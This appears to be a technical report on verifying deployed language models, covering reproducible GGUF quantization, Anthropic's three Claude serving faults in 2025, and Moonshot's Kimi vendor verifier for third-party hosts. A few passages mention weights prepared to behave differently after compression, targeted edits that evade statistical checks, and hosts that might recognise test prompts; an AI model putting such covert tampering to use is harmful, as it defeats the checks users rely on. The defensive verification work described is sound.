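Liu and Tsai couldn't recreate the importance matrix. They ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on the calibration text linked from its card, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the compressed file. Anyone rebuilding the file therefore needs the original matrix, not just a description of how it was made.

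The trial used bartowski's own GGUF conversions as the source weights, so a match doesn't show that a file came from the developer's signed checkpoint. Liu and Tsai tested the conversion step on one other Qwen model, and their conversion of the developer's checkpoint matched bartowski's exactly.

### Debian's reproducible builds

Developers of ordinary software have faced the same problem for years, because most people install compiled programs that someone else built from public source code. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes how Debian, a free operating system, deals with it. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

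Debian records the build environment in a `.buildinfo` file. According to the Debian Wiki, the file lists details such as the installed packages and the system architecture so that others can recreate the environment. A rebuilding service uses these files to repeat Debian's builds, and in May 2026 it reported a success rate of 97.2% for PC packages in Debian's next release. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, also runs a harder test that varies the environment, and 95.4% of PC packages passed it.

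These percentages can't be compared with Liu and Tsai's zero, because Debian's service counts successful rebuilds, while Liu and Tsai counted adequate records. The seven matches out of eight are a closer comparison, though they come from a small and favourable sample.

Debian also enforces the practice. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software now blocks new packages from entering the next release if they can't be reproduced, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible. In a follow-up message, *Re*, Gevers (2026) said there would be exceptions. Getting this far took more than a decade, and by May the project had fixed 4,347 bugs that affected reproducibility.

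Levsen lists timestamps and folder names as the most common causes of a mismatch, and developers can often remove these without changing what the program does. With GGUF files, the differences are in the weights themselves, so developers can't remove them. Two remedies in Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* would still work. Developers can stop the build environment from affecting the output, or they can record the environment.

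### A signed list of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose using both remedies. Whoever compresses a model would sign a manifest containing the hash of the source weights, the format of every tensor, the hash of the importance matrix, the tokenizer and other metadata, and the build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the compression and publish their results in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Users could then check the log without rebuilding anything themselves.

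They also want llama.cpp to turn contraction off by default, but the proposed change was still open in September 2026. Publishers would still need to record the environment, because the files can differ between llama.cpp releases and, as the blocks of zeros showed, between processors.

Comparing hashes reveals any edit if every honest rebuild gives the same file, but if honest rebuilds can differ, a tampered file may pass for one of them. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate small random edits from the differences between honest builds. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a checker who didn't know the original environment could miss about two million edits. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted edit that changed the model's next word, and the statistics did not reveal it.

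Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would save work, but it's weak against small edits. Suppose the file has *N* groups of 256 weights, someone has altered *m* of them, and a rebuilder checks *k* groups at random. The chance of finding at least one altered group is at least

1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million groups. If 100 groups are altered, checking 810,000 groups, or 3% of the file, gives a 95% chance of catching the change. If only one group is altered, the rebuilder has to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

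### Exact copies of files that don't work

An exact rebuild shows that a file was made from its inputs, but those inputs, including the trained weights, may be at fault. Levsen makes the same point about ordinary software, where an insecure program is still insecure after an exact rebuild. Someone can also prepare weights so that a model behaves differently after compression, and a rebuild would reproduce that behaviour without revealing it. The manifest identifies the importance matrix but doesn't show whether someone chose it in bad faith.

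Compression can also ruin a model without any error or tampering. Patodiya tested 305 files of models that can write code from Ollama's official library. Seven solved at most 6 of 164 programming problems, though less compressed versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched those in Ollama's files. One of the five, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, answered a simple problem with a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of the function, but no working code.

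The main cause was missing calibration. Four of the five files were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at different compression levels, and none solved any problems. When they were rebuilt with calibration, using an importance matrix, three of the four solved between 76 and 113 problems. But the same uncalibrated recipe worked on the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so you can't predict from the recipe alone which files will fail.

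The rebuilds did help diagnose the problem. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya compared the broken files with another uploader's calibrated ones and concluded that the conversions were defective. The exact matches showed that llama.cpp had done what its settings specified, so the fix was to change the settings.

Patodiya recommends that registries test every heavily compressed file on 15 easy programming problems before publishing it. The test takes about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A follow-up check of 66 files that had passed found none close to total failure. The test can still miss serious damage, however. The most compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 easy problems but only 10 of 49 others. A 4-bit version solved 28 of those 49.

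## Three serving faults in Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the serving software made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Claude customers only have access to a model running on someone else's servers, so unlike someone who downloads a GGUF file, they can't inspect the model file or try to rebuild it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the main account, attributes the whole decline in quality to infrastructure bugs. If that is right, the faults arose entirely in deployment, and a hash check on the weights would have passed throughout. Outsiders can't check the account against Anthropic's logs, but it mostly agrees with the notices the company posted at the time.

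Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them, so it has to validate every infrastructure change on each platform.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic finds that its TPU software sometimes drops the likeliest token, and adds a workaround |
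| 5 August 2025 | Some Sonnet 4 requests start going to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration starts corrupting output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 25 or 26 August | New sampling code exposes a compiler fault |
| 28 August | The corruption ends on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change sends more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | Misrouting reaches its worst hour |
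| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and rolls back the sampling code on Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic rolls back the sampling code on Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| 18 September | The routing fix reaches all of Bedrock |

The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the new sampling code. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, dates the resulting fault from 26 August to 5 September. On 9 September, the notices described the routing fault as resolved on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

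### Who was affected, and how

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Some shorter requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse.

The fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

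About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests. But the requests weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

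The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might include Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The cause was a misconfiguration, involving a performance optimisation, on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice, according to which the Opus 4.1 problem lasted 56.5 hours and also affected tool calling. Anthropic does not give the percentage of requests affected by this fault.

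The third fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, so Claude had to use a less likely one. Anthropic confirmed this on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, the evidence was user complaints consistent with the fault. Engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution. The postmortem therefore makes a weaker claim about Sonnet 4 than the notice of 9 September, which had listed it as affected.

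The second and third faults both disturbed token selection on TPUs and began within about a day of each other. The misconfiguration caused the Thai characters, while the compiler fault would more often have produced a plausible second-best word, which is much harder for a reader to notice. Anthropic gives no percentage for the compiler fault either.

### Top-p and top-k sampling

A model's vocabulary contains many very unlikely tokens, so sampling from all of it would occasionally produce nonsense. Top-p sampling prevents this by adding up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most likely token, and discarding the tokens that remain once the total reaches a threshold *p*. Anthropic typically sets *p* to 0.99 or 0.999.

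Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, and *p* is 0.99. The first three add up to 0.97 and the first four to 0.995, so the engine keeps four tokens and discards the fifth. If a fault removed the first token, the engine would pick the second about two thirds of the time instead of about 20% of the time.

Ranking a whole vocabulary by probability is slow, particularly on TPUs, where Anthropic's models are spread over tens of chips or more that have to exchange data to do the sorting. A top-k operation is faster because it finds only the *k* highest values, and Anthropic used an approximate version that is faster still.

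*Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains the method behind the version in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. It divides the values into buckets, keeps the highest value in each bucket, and sorts those. For example, suppose the engine wants the top three of these nine scores:

9, 8, 1 | 7, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 4

The largest values in the buckets are 9, 7 and 6, but the true top three are 9, 8 and 7. The method misses the 8 because it is in the same bucket as the 9. JAX's default target is to find 95% of the true top values.

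A value is lost only if a higher one is in the same bucket, so lower-ranked tokens are the most likely to be lost. This does little harm to top-p sampling, because those tokens are rarely picked. The highest value overall is always the highest in its bucket, so a correct implementation never loses it.

### The workaround that hid a second bug

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, even though the engine should always pick that token at that setting. Engineers added a workaround.

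They later traced the problem to number formats. Claude's next-token probabilities were in bfloat16, but a TPU's vector processor works natively in single precision, so XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, can run some operations in single precision to save time. The setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this by default. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token therefore used different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

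Suppose, for illustration, that the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4000. Bfloat16 stores both as about 0.4004. A step in single precision computes the highest probability as 0.4005. If a later step in bfloat16 keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4005, it rejects both.

Anthropic concluded that this was the expected behaviour of the setting, not a compiler bug. The setting can surprise developers who don't know about it, as TensorRT's TF32 default can.

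In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, including results that left out the most likely token.

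Because the two bugs produced the same symptom, removing the workaround looked safer than it was. A test for the precision mismatch would have passed after the rewrite. To find the other bug before release, engineers would have needed to remove the workaround and check for the symptom itself across the batch sizes and models they served. The postmortem describes the workaround only for temperature zero, so it isn't clear whether the top-k bug affected requests at higher temperatures before August.

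### Why debugging tools changed the result

With the top-k bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before and after the top-k operation and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic doesn't explain why the debugging tools had an effect, but it was probably because of how XLA compiles programs.

The XLA compiler fuses neighbouring operations into a single kernel. A debugging statement that prints an intermediate value changes the program XLA compiles. According to JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints*, XLA may then fuse the operations differently, which can change the numerical results.

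*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Google's TPUs. A program rounded a number to 16 bits, converted it back to 32 bits and subtracted the result from the original to get the rounding error. In the fused kernel, XLA kept the number in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so the program subtracted the number from itself. All 131,072 results were zero, although at least 93.7% should not have been. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the chip had to write the intermediate value to memory in 16-bit form, which restored the rounding and made the fault disappear.

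Programmers call a bug that vanishes under observation a "Heisenbug". Anthropic's engineers did eventually reduce the top-k bug to a short program, which gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and sent the program to the XLA team.

Google tests its XLA compiler with nearly 200,000 test cases, according to Cano and colleagues, and one pass through them takes well over a million runs because each case runs on several types of hardware. The tests still miss faults because operations, shapes and memory layouts can be combined in far more ways than that. Google's newer methods, which include testing operations taken from real workloads, have led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, most of which produced wrong numbers without raising an error.

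Roune, who led the software for the third generation of TPUs, writes in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that intermittent wrong results are the worst kind of AI software bug. Roune thinks approximate top-k was a new operation that hadn't been tested enough. That seems plausible, but Google's engineers had published the algorithm in 2022, so it wasn't new by the time of the incident.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

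Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also did spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first. None of this caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it picks an odd word halfway through a solution, it may still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer records no error.

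Benchmarks are also noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. The standard error of that score is about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the requests went to the wrong servers and every one of those answers was wrong, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. And someone who spot-checked 50 Sonnet 4 answers in early August would have had a 67% chance of seeing no misrouted requests.

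The timing of the tests also mattered for the routing fault. The fault became much worse after a load-balancing change, which didn't alter the model and wouldn't normally prompt new quality tests. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that change.

The complaints were hard to interpret. In early August, they looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Willison says complaints that a model has gotten worse often turn out to be unfounded, so a company has some reason to discount them. By the end of the month, three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and no single cause could explain them all.

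Privacy controls slowed the search further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so an engineer who saw a complaint online might be unable to open the conversation and reproduce the problem. Even the conversation might not have been enough to reproduce the top-k bug, because the fault depended on batch size, and an engineer would also have needed to know how many other requests the server was handling.

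InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn's criticism on the forum Hacker News. Hearn was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He noted that the program demonstrating the compiler bug only printed its output, and that Anthropic's planned remedies relied on more evaluations.

Hearn has a point. The most likely token must always be on the shortlist, and testing this rule would require no benchmark, labelled answers or numerical tolerance. But a test of the top-k operation alone might have passed, because the operation might have compiled differently there than inside the serving program. The test would have to run in the program that customers use, at realistic batch sizes. A permanent check would be part of that program, so it wouldn't matter if adding it changed how XLA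 compiled the code.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic corrected the routing logic, rolled back the misconfiguration and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. That test should catch Thai text in an English answer, but it wouldn't catch a second-best word or a syntax error written in ordinary characters.

For the compiler fault, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k and moved some other operations to single precision. Exact top-k reduced efficiency much less than it once had, and the company accepted the small loss. The change can slightly alter which tokens fall inside the top-p threshold, so it may slightly affect some customers' output. Anthropic also worked with the XLA team on the underlying bug.

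Exact top-k avoids this bug, but other compiler faults can still affect it. One bug that Cano and colleagues describe affected a sorting method that XLA used to find the top values in small batches. The compiler calculated the positions of those values incorrectly. In a language model the position identifies the token, so such an error could select the wrong token.

Anthropic also developed evaluations that can better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. Greater sensitivity has a downside if it causes false alarms. Cano and colleagues report that, in Google's experience, even a 5% false alarm rate is enough to make compiler engineers ignore later warnings.

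The most useful change is probably the plan to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, because a test on a separate server can't detect that the load balancer is sending requests to the wrong servers. Such evaluations would still need many requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, it takes about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted. At Bedrock's peak of 0.18%, it takes about 1,700. Because the routing was sticky, each request would have to be in a separate session. They would also have to detect that the misrouted answer was worse, which is difficult from a single reply.

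Anthropic also plans to develop better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and it asks users to keep reporting problems. User reports helped its engineers isolate the faults when the formal evaluations did not.

### Which methods could have caught each fault

Anthropic doesn't say whether it tried hooks or graph comparison. The assessment below is an inference from its postmortem. "Replay" means running a served answer through a trusted copy of the model to measure how likely that copy was to produce each token. A later section covers this method.

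| Fault | Hooks | Graph comparison | Replay | Monitoring routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Only by comparing the two types of server | Might show how the servers differed, but not where requests went | Possibly, with enough misrouted answers | Yes |
| Corrupted output | Probably, if they recorded the final probabilities | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Likeliest token dropped | Possibly, but they might make the fault vanish | Probably not | Yes at temperature zero, otherwise only over many tokens | No |

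The routing fault could have been detected with the simplest method, which was to log each request's length and the type of server that handled it. The log would have shown short requests going to the long-context servers, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer or read a customer's conversation.

Replaying outputs through a healthy copy of the model works well for detecting the corrupted output, because that copy would give a Thai word in an English answer a probability close to zero. It is harder to detect when the most likely token has been dropped, because the second most likely token is often a reasonable choice. At temperature zero, a single clear departure from the most likely token is suspicious, though rounding can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. At higher temperatures, an analyst would have to show that the most likely tokens appeared less often than their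 probabilities predicted.

Ordinary hooks on the model's layers would have recorded normal activations during the compiler fault, because the error came after the model had calculated its probabilities. To find the error, an engineer would have had to compare those probabilities with the shortlist, and recording them could have changed the compiled program. Google can now avoid this problem by pausing the chip at the start of a fused kernel, stepping through the unmodified code and reading the values directly from the registers.

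A graph comparison would probably have missed the top-k fault, because the graph would have shown a correct top-k operation in the right place. In Google's rounding example, too, the optimised graph still contained both conversions, and XLA dropped them only when it generated the chip's instructions. Of the compiler bugs fixed as a result of Google's automated testing, 43% were in that lowest layer, below the graphs that tools such as Scalify compare.

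Anthropic could also have compared its own API with Bedrock and Vertex AI. Neither the corrupted output nor the compiler fault affected those two platforms, so sending the same prompts to all three might have revealed both faults.

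## Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has much less control over who serves its Kimi K2 models than Anthropic has over who serves Claude, because Moonshot publishes the weights and any company with enough GPUs can run them and sell access. In 2025 Moonshot therefore published a conformance test, a fixed set of requests and scoring rules that anyone can use to compare a host with Moonshot's own service.

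Other open models had the same problem. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a test of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave each host a 30-question mathematics exam 32 times. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so the model used medium effort when the test had asked for high. By 20 August, after a fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. Willison wanted a conformance test for such models but thought this would be difficult because the same model can answer the same request differently each time.

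### Wrong settings and subtler faults

Moonshot had similar trouble after it released K2 Thinking, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users reported odd benchmark scores, and according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a large share came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. It also checks that programs pass the model's earlier reasoning back correctly.

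Settings didn't explain all of the hosts' behavior. Moonshot saw a stark difference between its own service and another company's on a test called LiveBenchmark, then found similar differences at many hosts. Moonshot doesn't give the scores. It worried that customers would blame the model for the hosts' faults.

Moonshot had already built a narrower test, the K2 Vendor Verifier, for an earlier version of K2. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers could not easily check it.

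### Scoring a host's tool calls

The K2 Vendor Verifier focuses on tool calls. A tool call is a request, generated by the model, for a program to do something, such as search the web. The details of the request should follow the program's specified format, called a schema. If they don't, the program usually can't act on them.

The test has 4,000 requests, each with a conversation and a list of tools. A tester sends them to a host and compares the results with stored answers from the official service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents an open-source evaluation framework's version of the test, shows a request in which the user shares phone screenshots during a rambling chat. The model could have searched the web or fetched a page, but the official service replied without using either tool.

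The main score measures whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. If *TP* is the number of requests on which both call a tool, *FP* the number on which only the host does, and *FN* the number on which only the official service does, then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

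Suppose that out of 100 requests, the official service calls a tool on 40, the host on 35, and both on 30. The host's precision is 30/35, or 86%, its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its F1 is 80%. F1 ignores the 55 requests on which neither service calls a tool. A measure that counted such requests as agreement would give a score of 60% to a host that never called a tool.

The second score, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the schema. If 32 of the 35 calls fit, the score is 91%.

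An earlier version of the test measured the distance between a host's totals and the official ones, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an automatically generated summary of the project. But the totals can match even if the host's model calls tools on the wrong requests, just as accuracy can stay the same while hundreds of answers flip.

### Why a correct host scores below 100%

Because sampling is random, even the official service doesn't always make the same decision twice. Suppose it calls a tool on request *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. Two independent runs will each call a tool about Σ*q*ᵢ times, and both will do so on about Σ*q*ᵢ² requests. Comparing one run with the other therefore gives

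F1 ≈ Σ*q*ᵢ² / Σ*q*ᵢ

Even when a server runs the model correctly, F1 is 1,250/1,500, or 83%, if 1,000 requests always lead to a tool call, another 1,000 do so half the time, and the rest never do.

Moonshot AI measured this effect by running its own service repeatedly. *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports an average F1 of 84% for K2-0905, the September 2025 version, with a lowest score of 82.71%. For K2 Thinking, the average was 76% and the lowest score was 75.81%, and Moonshot accepts any host above 73%. Two hosts fell short on K2 Thinking, NovitaAI with 72.22% and Chutes with 68.10%. NovitaAI missed the threshold by less than a point, but it scored 3.6 points below the lowest official run, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

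Because of randomness, a host with a wrong setting can also score higher than a second run of the official service. Suppose the official service has a 60% chance of calling a tool on each of 1,000 requests. Two official runs compared with each other would have an F1 of about 60%. A host that wrongly used a temperature of zero would, roughly speaking, always choose the likelier option and call a tool every time. It would match all 600 official calls and add 400 more, for an F1 of 75%.

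### Three faults between the model and vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran the test on K2-0905 in vLLM and got a terrible result. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls on the 4,000 requests, all of them valid. The vLLM deployment made 248, of which 218 were valid.

Most of the missing tool calls had come out as ordinary text. To narrow down the cause, the developer filled in Moonshot's prompt template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to the engine. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

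The template has an option that ends the prompt with a marker opening the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function declares by name. Moonshot's function accepted this option through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without an error. Moonshot fixed the problem by declaring the option by name.

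The developer then found a second fault, in conversations that already contained tool calls. When the text accompanying an earlier call was empty, vLLM converted it into a list with one empty item. The template was written to handle only text, so it printed the list into the prompt as code, including the brackets. Moonshot changed the template to accept both text and lists.

The third fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output. K2 is supposed to label its calls with IDs such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because the conversation included IDs from another system. The parser required a dot and discarded the whole call if the ID lacked one. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old IDs before they reach the model, and Moonshot advises hosts to do the same. The first two repairs also helped, because K2 follows its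 own format more reliably when the prompt is clean.

vLLM published scores from before and after the repairs, but not after each one. Afterwards, the deployment made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. (The article's text gives 971 valid calls, its table 1,007.) F1 was 83.57%, which is between the lowest and the average score of the official service's own re-runs. On the question of when to call a tool, vLLM now agreed with the official service about as well as that service agreed with itself.

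Schema accuracy, however, had fallen from 88% to 76%, because the deployment was making many more calls and some were invalid. The developer found that K2 sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. This is a known hallucination of the model, according to vLLM. Moonshot's service prevents it with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would call an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent.

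The test measures similarity to Moonshot's product, which includes safeguards that the published weights don't. K2's tendency to call missing tools comes from training, and Moonshot's service hides it. A host could therefore run the weights perfectly and still do badly on the test.

All three faults were outside the computation graph, so a tool such as EMERGE wouldn't have found them.

### Scores across hosts in November 2025

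Moonshot AI tested hosts of K2-0905 on 15 November 2025. These are some of the results:

| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovitaAI | 1,299 | 1,299 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 1,302 | 99.77% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% |
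| Baseten | 1,243 | 901 | 72.49% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |

Volc and AtlasCloud score about the same as the last four services. All six probably have the problem that the vLLM developer found. Two of the six are the open-source engines themselves, and a host that used either one without adding its own version of the Enforcer would probably get a similar score.

Groq and Nebius had F1 scores of only 69.52% and 50.60%, partly because they called tools too rarely. Nebius made about half as many calls as the official service, so its F1 couldn't have been above 67% even if every call had matched.

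Groq's case shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a score. In a forum thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq told customers that it was working on constrained decoding, the technique behind the Enforcer. In the meantime, it had changed its parser to return an error when the model tried to call a tool and failed, so that customers could retry. Turning bad calls into errors would also raise a host's schema accuracy and lower its F1, which is the pattern in Groq's results. The thread doesn't establish that the parser change caused this pattern.

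### The 2026 Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model in 2026. It has six checks:

| Check | What it involves | Faults it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sending requests with various settings | A service that doesn't enforce the required temperature, top-p and other limits |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, for about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
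| MMMU Pro | Answering questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solving mathematics problems with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantisation |
| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-call test described above | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software over many steps | Faults that build up during agentic work |

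A host must pass pre-verification before it goes on to the benchmarks. Pre-verification would catch the host in the earlier example that gained points by using a temperature of zero.

The tests include AIME because some faults become visible only in long outputs, and each AIME answer can run to 98,304 tokens. An engine keeps attention data from earlier tokens in the KV cache, and an error there affects everything the model writes afterwards. Moonshot AI reports a score of 98.4% for its own service, averaged over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. Chance should move that average by no more than about 0.4 points, so a host that scored 95% would almost certainly have a fault. The official scores on the two image tests are 91.0% for OCRBench and 78.8% for MMMU Pro.

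Moonshot ran the whole sequence in about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, or about 240 GPU-hours in total. A hosting company can do that before a launch but might not want to repeat it after every software update. Outsiders can't run all of it, because Moonshot hasn't released the SWE-bench check, which depends on its own sandbox.

Moonshot also planned a public leaderboard. It now gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. Baseten, one of the hosts in the November table, says it prepared for Kimi K3 by running pre-release versions of vLLM and SGLang with the teams that develop them. It also used K3's 4-bit weights as Moonshot supplied them, which avoided a conversion step.

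### A host's reply

In *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks AI reports that its hosted version of K2.5, the predecessor to K2.6, matched the official service on Moonshot's tests. Fireworks disagrees with Moonshot about sampling settings, however. It uses Moonshot's values as defaults but lets customers change them, because developers expect to be able to. A customer who changes them may get worse answers even when the service is working correctly.

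Fireworks also found faults that a benchmark score might not reveal. Some customers' software sent an empty reasoning field with earlier messages, and the template wrote the word "None" into the prompt, which confused the model. About 1% of the time, on some requests that needed a tool, K2.5 ended its answer while it was still reasoning and never made the call. Fireworks now blocks the end-of-answer token during reasoning and says Moonshot's service has a similar rule. On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty responses marked as successful, so customers' programs didn't retry.

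These are a company's statements about its own product, though some are admissions. Fireworks also points out that Moonshot's tool-call test for K2.5 runs only with reasoning switched off. Fireworks still sees unstable output when K2.5 combines reasoning with tool calls, and thinks the model itself causes it.

### Tests for gpt-oss and MiniMax M2

OpenAI published a test for gpt-oss in the month it released the model. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that hosts tend to make mistakes when converting conversations into a new format called harmony, returning the model's reasoning between tool calls so that the model can continue from it, and supporting an unfamiliar 4-bit number format.

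The test sends each tool-calling task several times and checks whether the model chose the right tool. A host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all *k* succeed. Pass^k is much stricter, since a host that succeeds on 98% of attempts would score only about 90% with five attempts per task.

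OpenAI calls this a smoke test and recommends following it with longer benchmarks. Unlike Moonshot's test, it has right answers that don't depend on how an official service behaved. OpenAI also published a simple PyTorch implementation, so a host can examine the reference directly.

MiniMax, which also publishes its model weights, offers a verifier for its M2 model. According to EvalScope, the default set has 102 requests, and a correct deployment should match the expected tool-call behaviour 98% of the time. This is a different measure from F1, but such a high target only makes sense if M2's behaviour rarely varies on those requests, whereas K2's often varies on Moonshot's.

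### What a good score can miss

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades. In its 2025 newsletter, it presented the test as a way to choose a provider on performance as well as cost and speed, and said the official service had done better on tool calls in independent tests. Hosts can rerun the public part of the test, which makes it harder for Moonshot to misreport their scores, but they can't inspect the official service. If that service was faulty when Moonshot stored the answers it gave, a correct host would lose points for behaving differently. The Claude incident shows that a developer's own servers can be faulty for weeks.

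The same issue arises when people use the test on other models. EvalScope's *Evaluating in the Wild* describes a general version in which K2 Thinking labeled which requests need a tool. A low score on that version means that a model's choices about when to call a tool often differ from K2 Thinking's labels, which aren't always right.

A host could also tune its service to the public requests, or recognise them and send them to better servers. EvalScope has 2,000 requests for K2 Thinking, half of the full set. If the other half stays private, Moonshot could catch such a host by comparing its results on the two halves.

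Even an honest score measures only whether the host called a tool and whether the call's format was valid. The test doesn't check whether the host picked the same tool as the official service, or whether a search query made sense. EvalScope keeps the official calls in its data so that later versions can compare them.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, avoids the problem of recognisable test prompts by checking real traffic. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, says the company examines every tool call for three faults: invalid JSON (the text format that tool calls use), a tool the request didn't offer, and arguments that don't fit the tool's schema. It also measures how often each host calls a tool when one is available. Customers differ between hosts, so OpenRouter gives large customers less weight and compares the same app across hosts.

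On both measures, hosts varied significantly more than standard benchmarks suggested. Clark doesn't believe any host has deliberately degraded a model, but OpenRouter depends on these companies as partners and hadn't published its full data. It started routing some customers to the hosts with the best tool-calling records. Real traffic has no official answers to compare with, so a well-formed call counts as a success even if the model shouldn't have made it. A customer who wants to know whether a host is running the right model needs a statistical test of the host's outputs.

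## Testing a hosted model from its outputs

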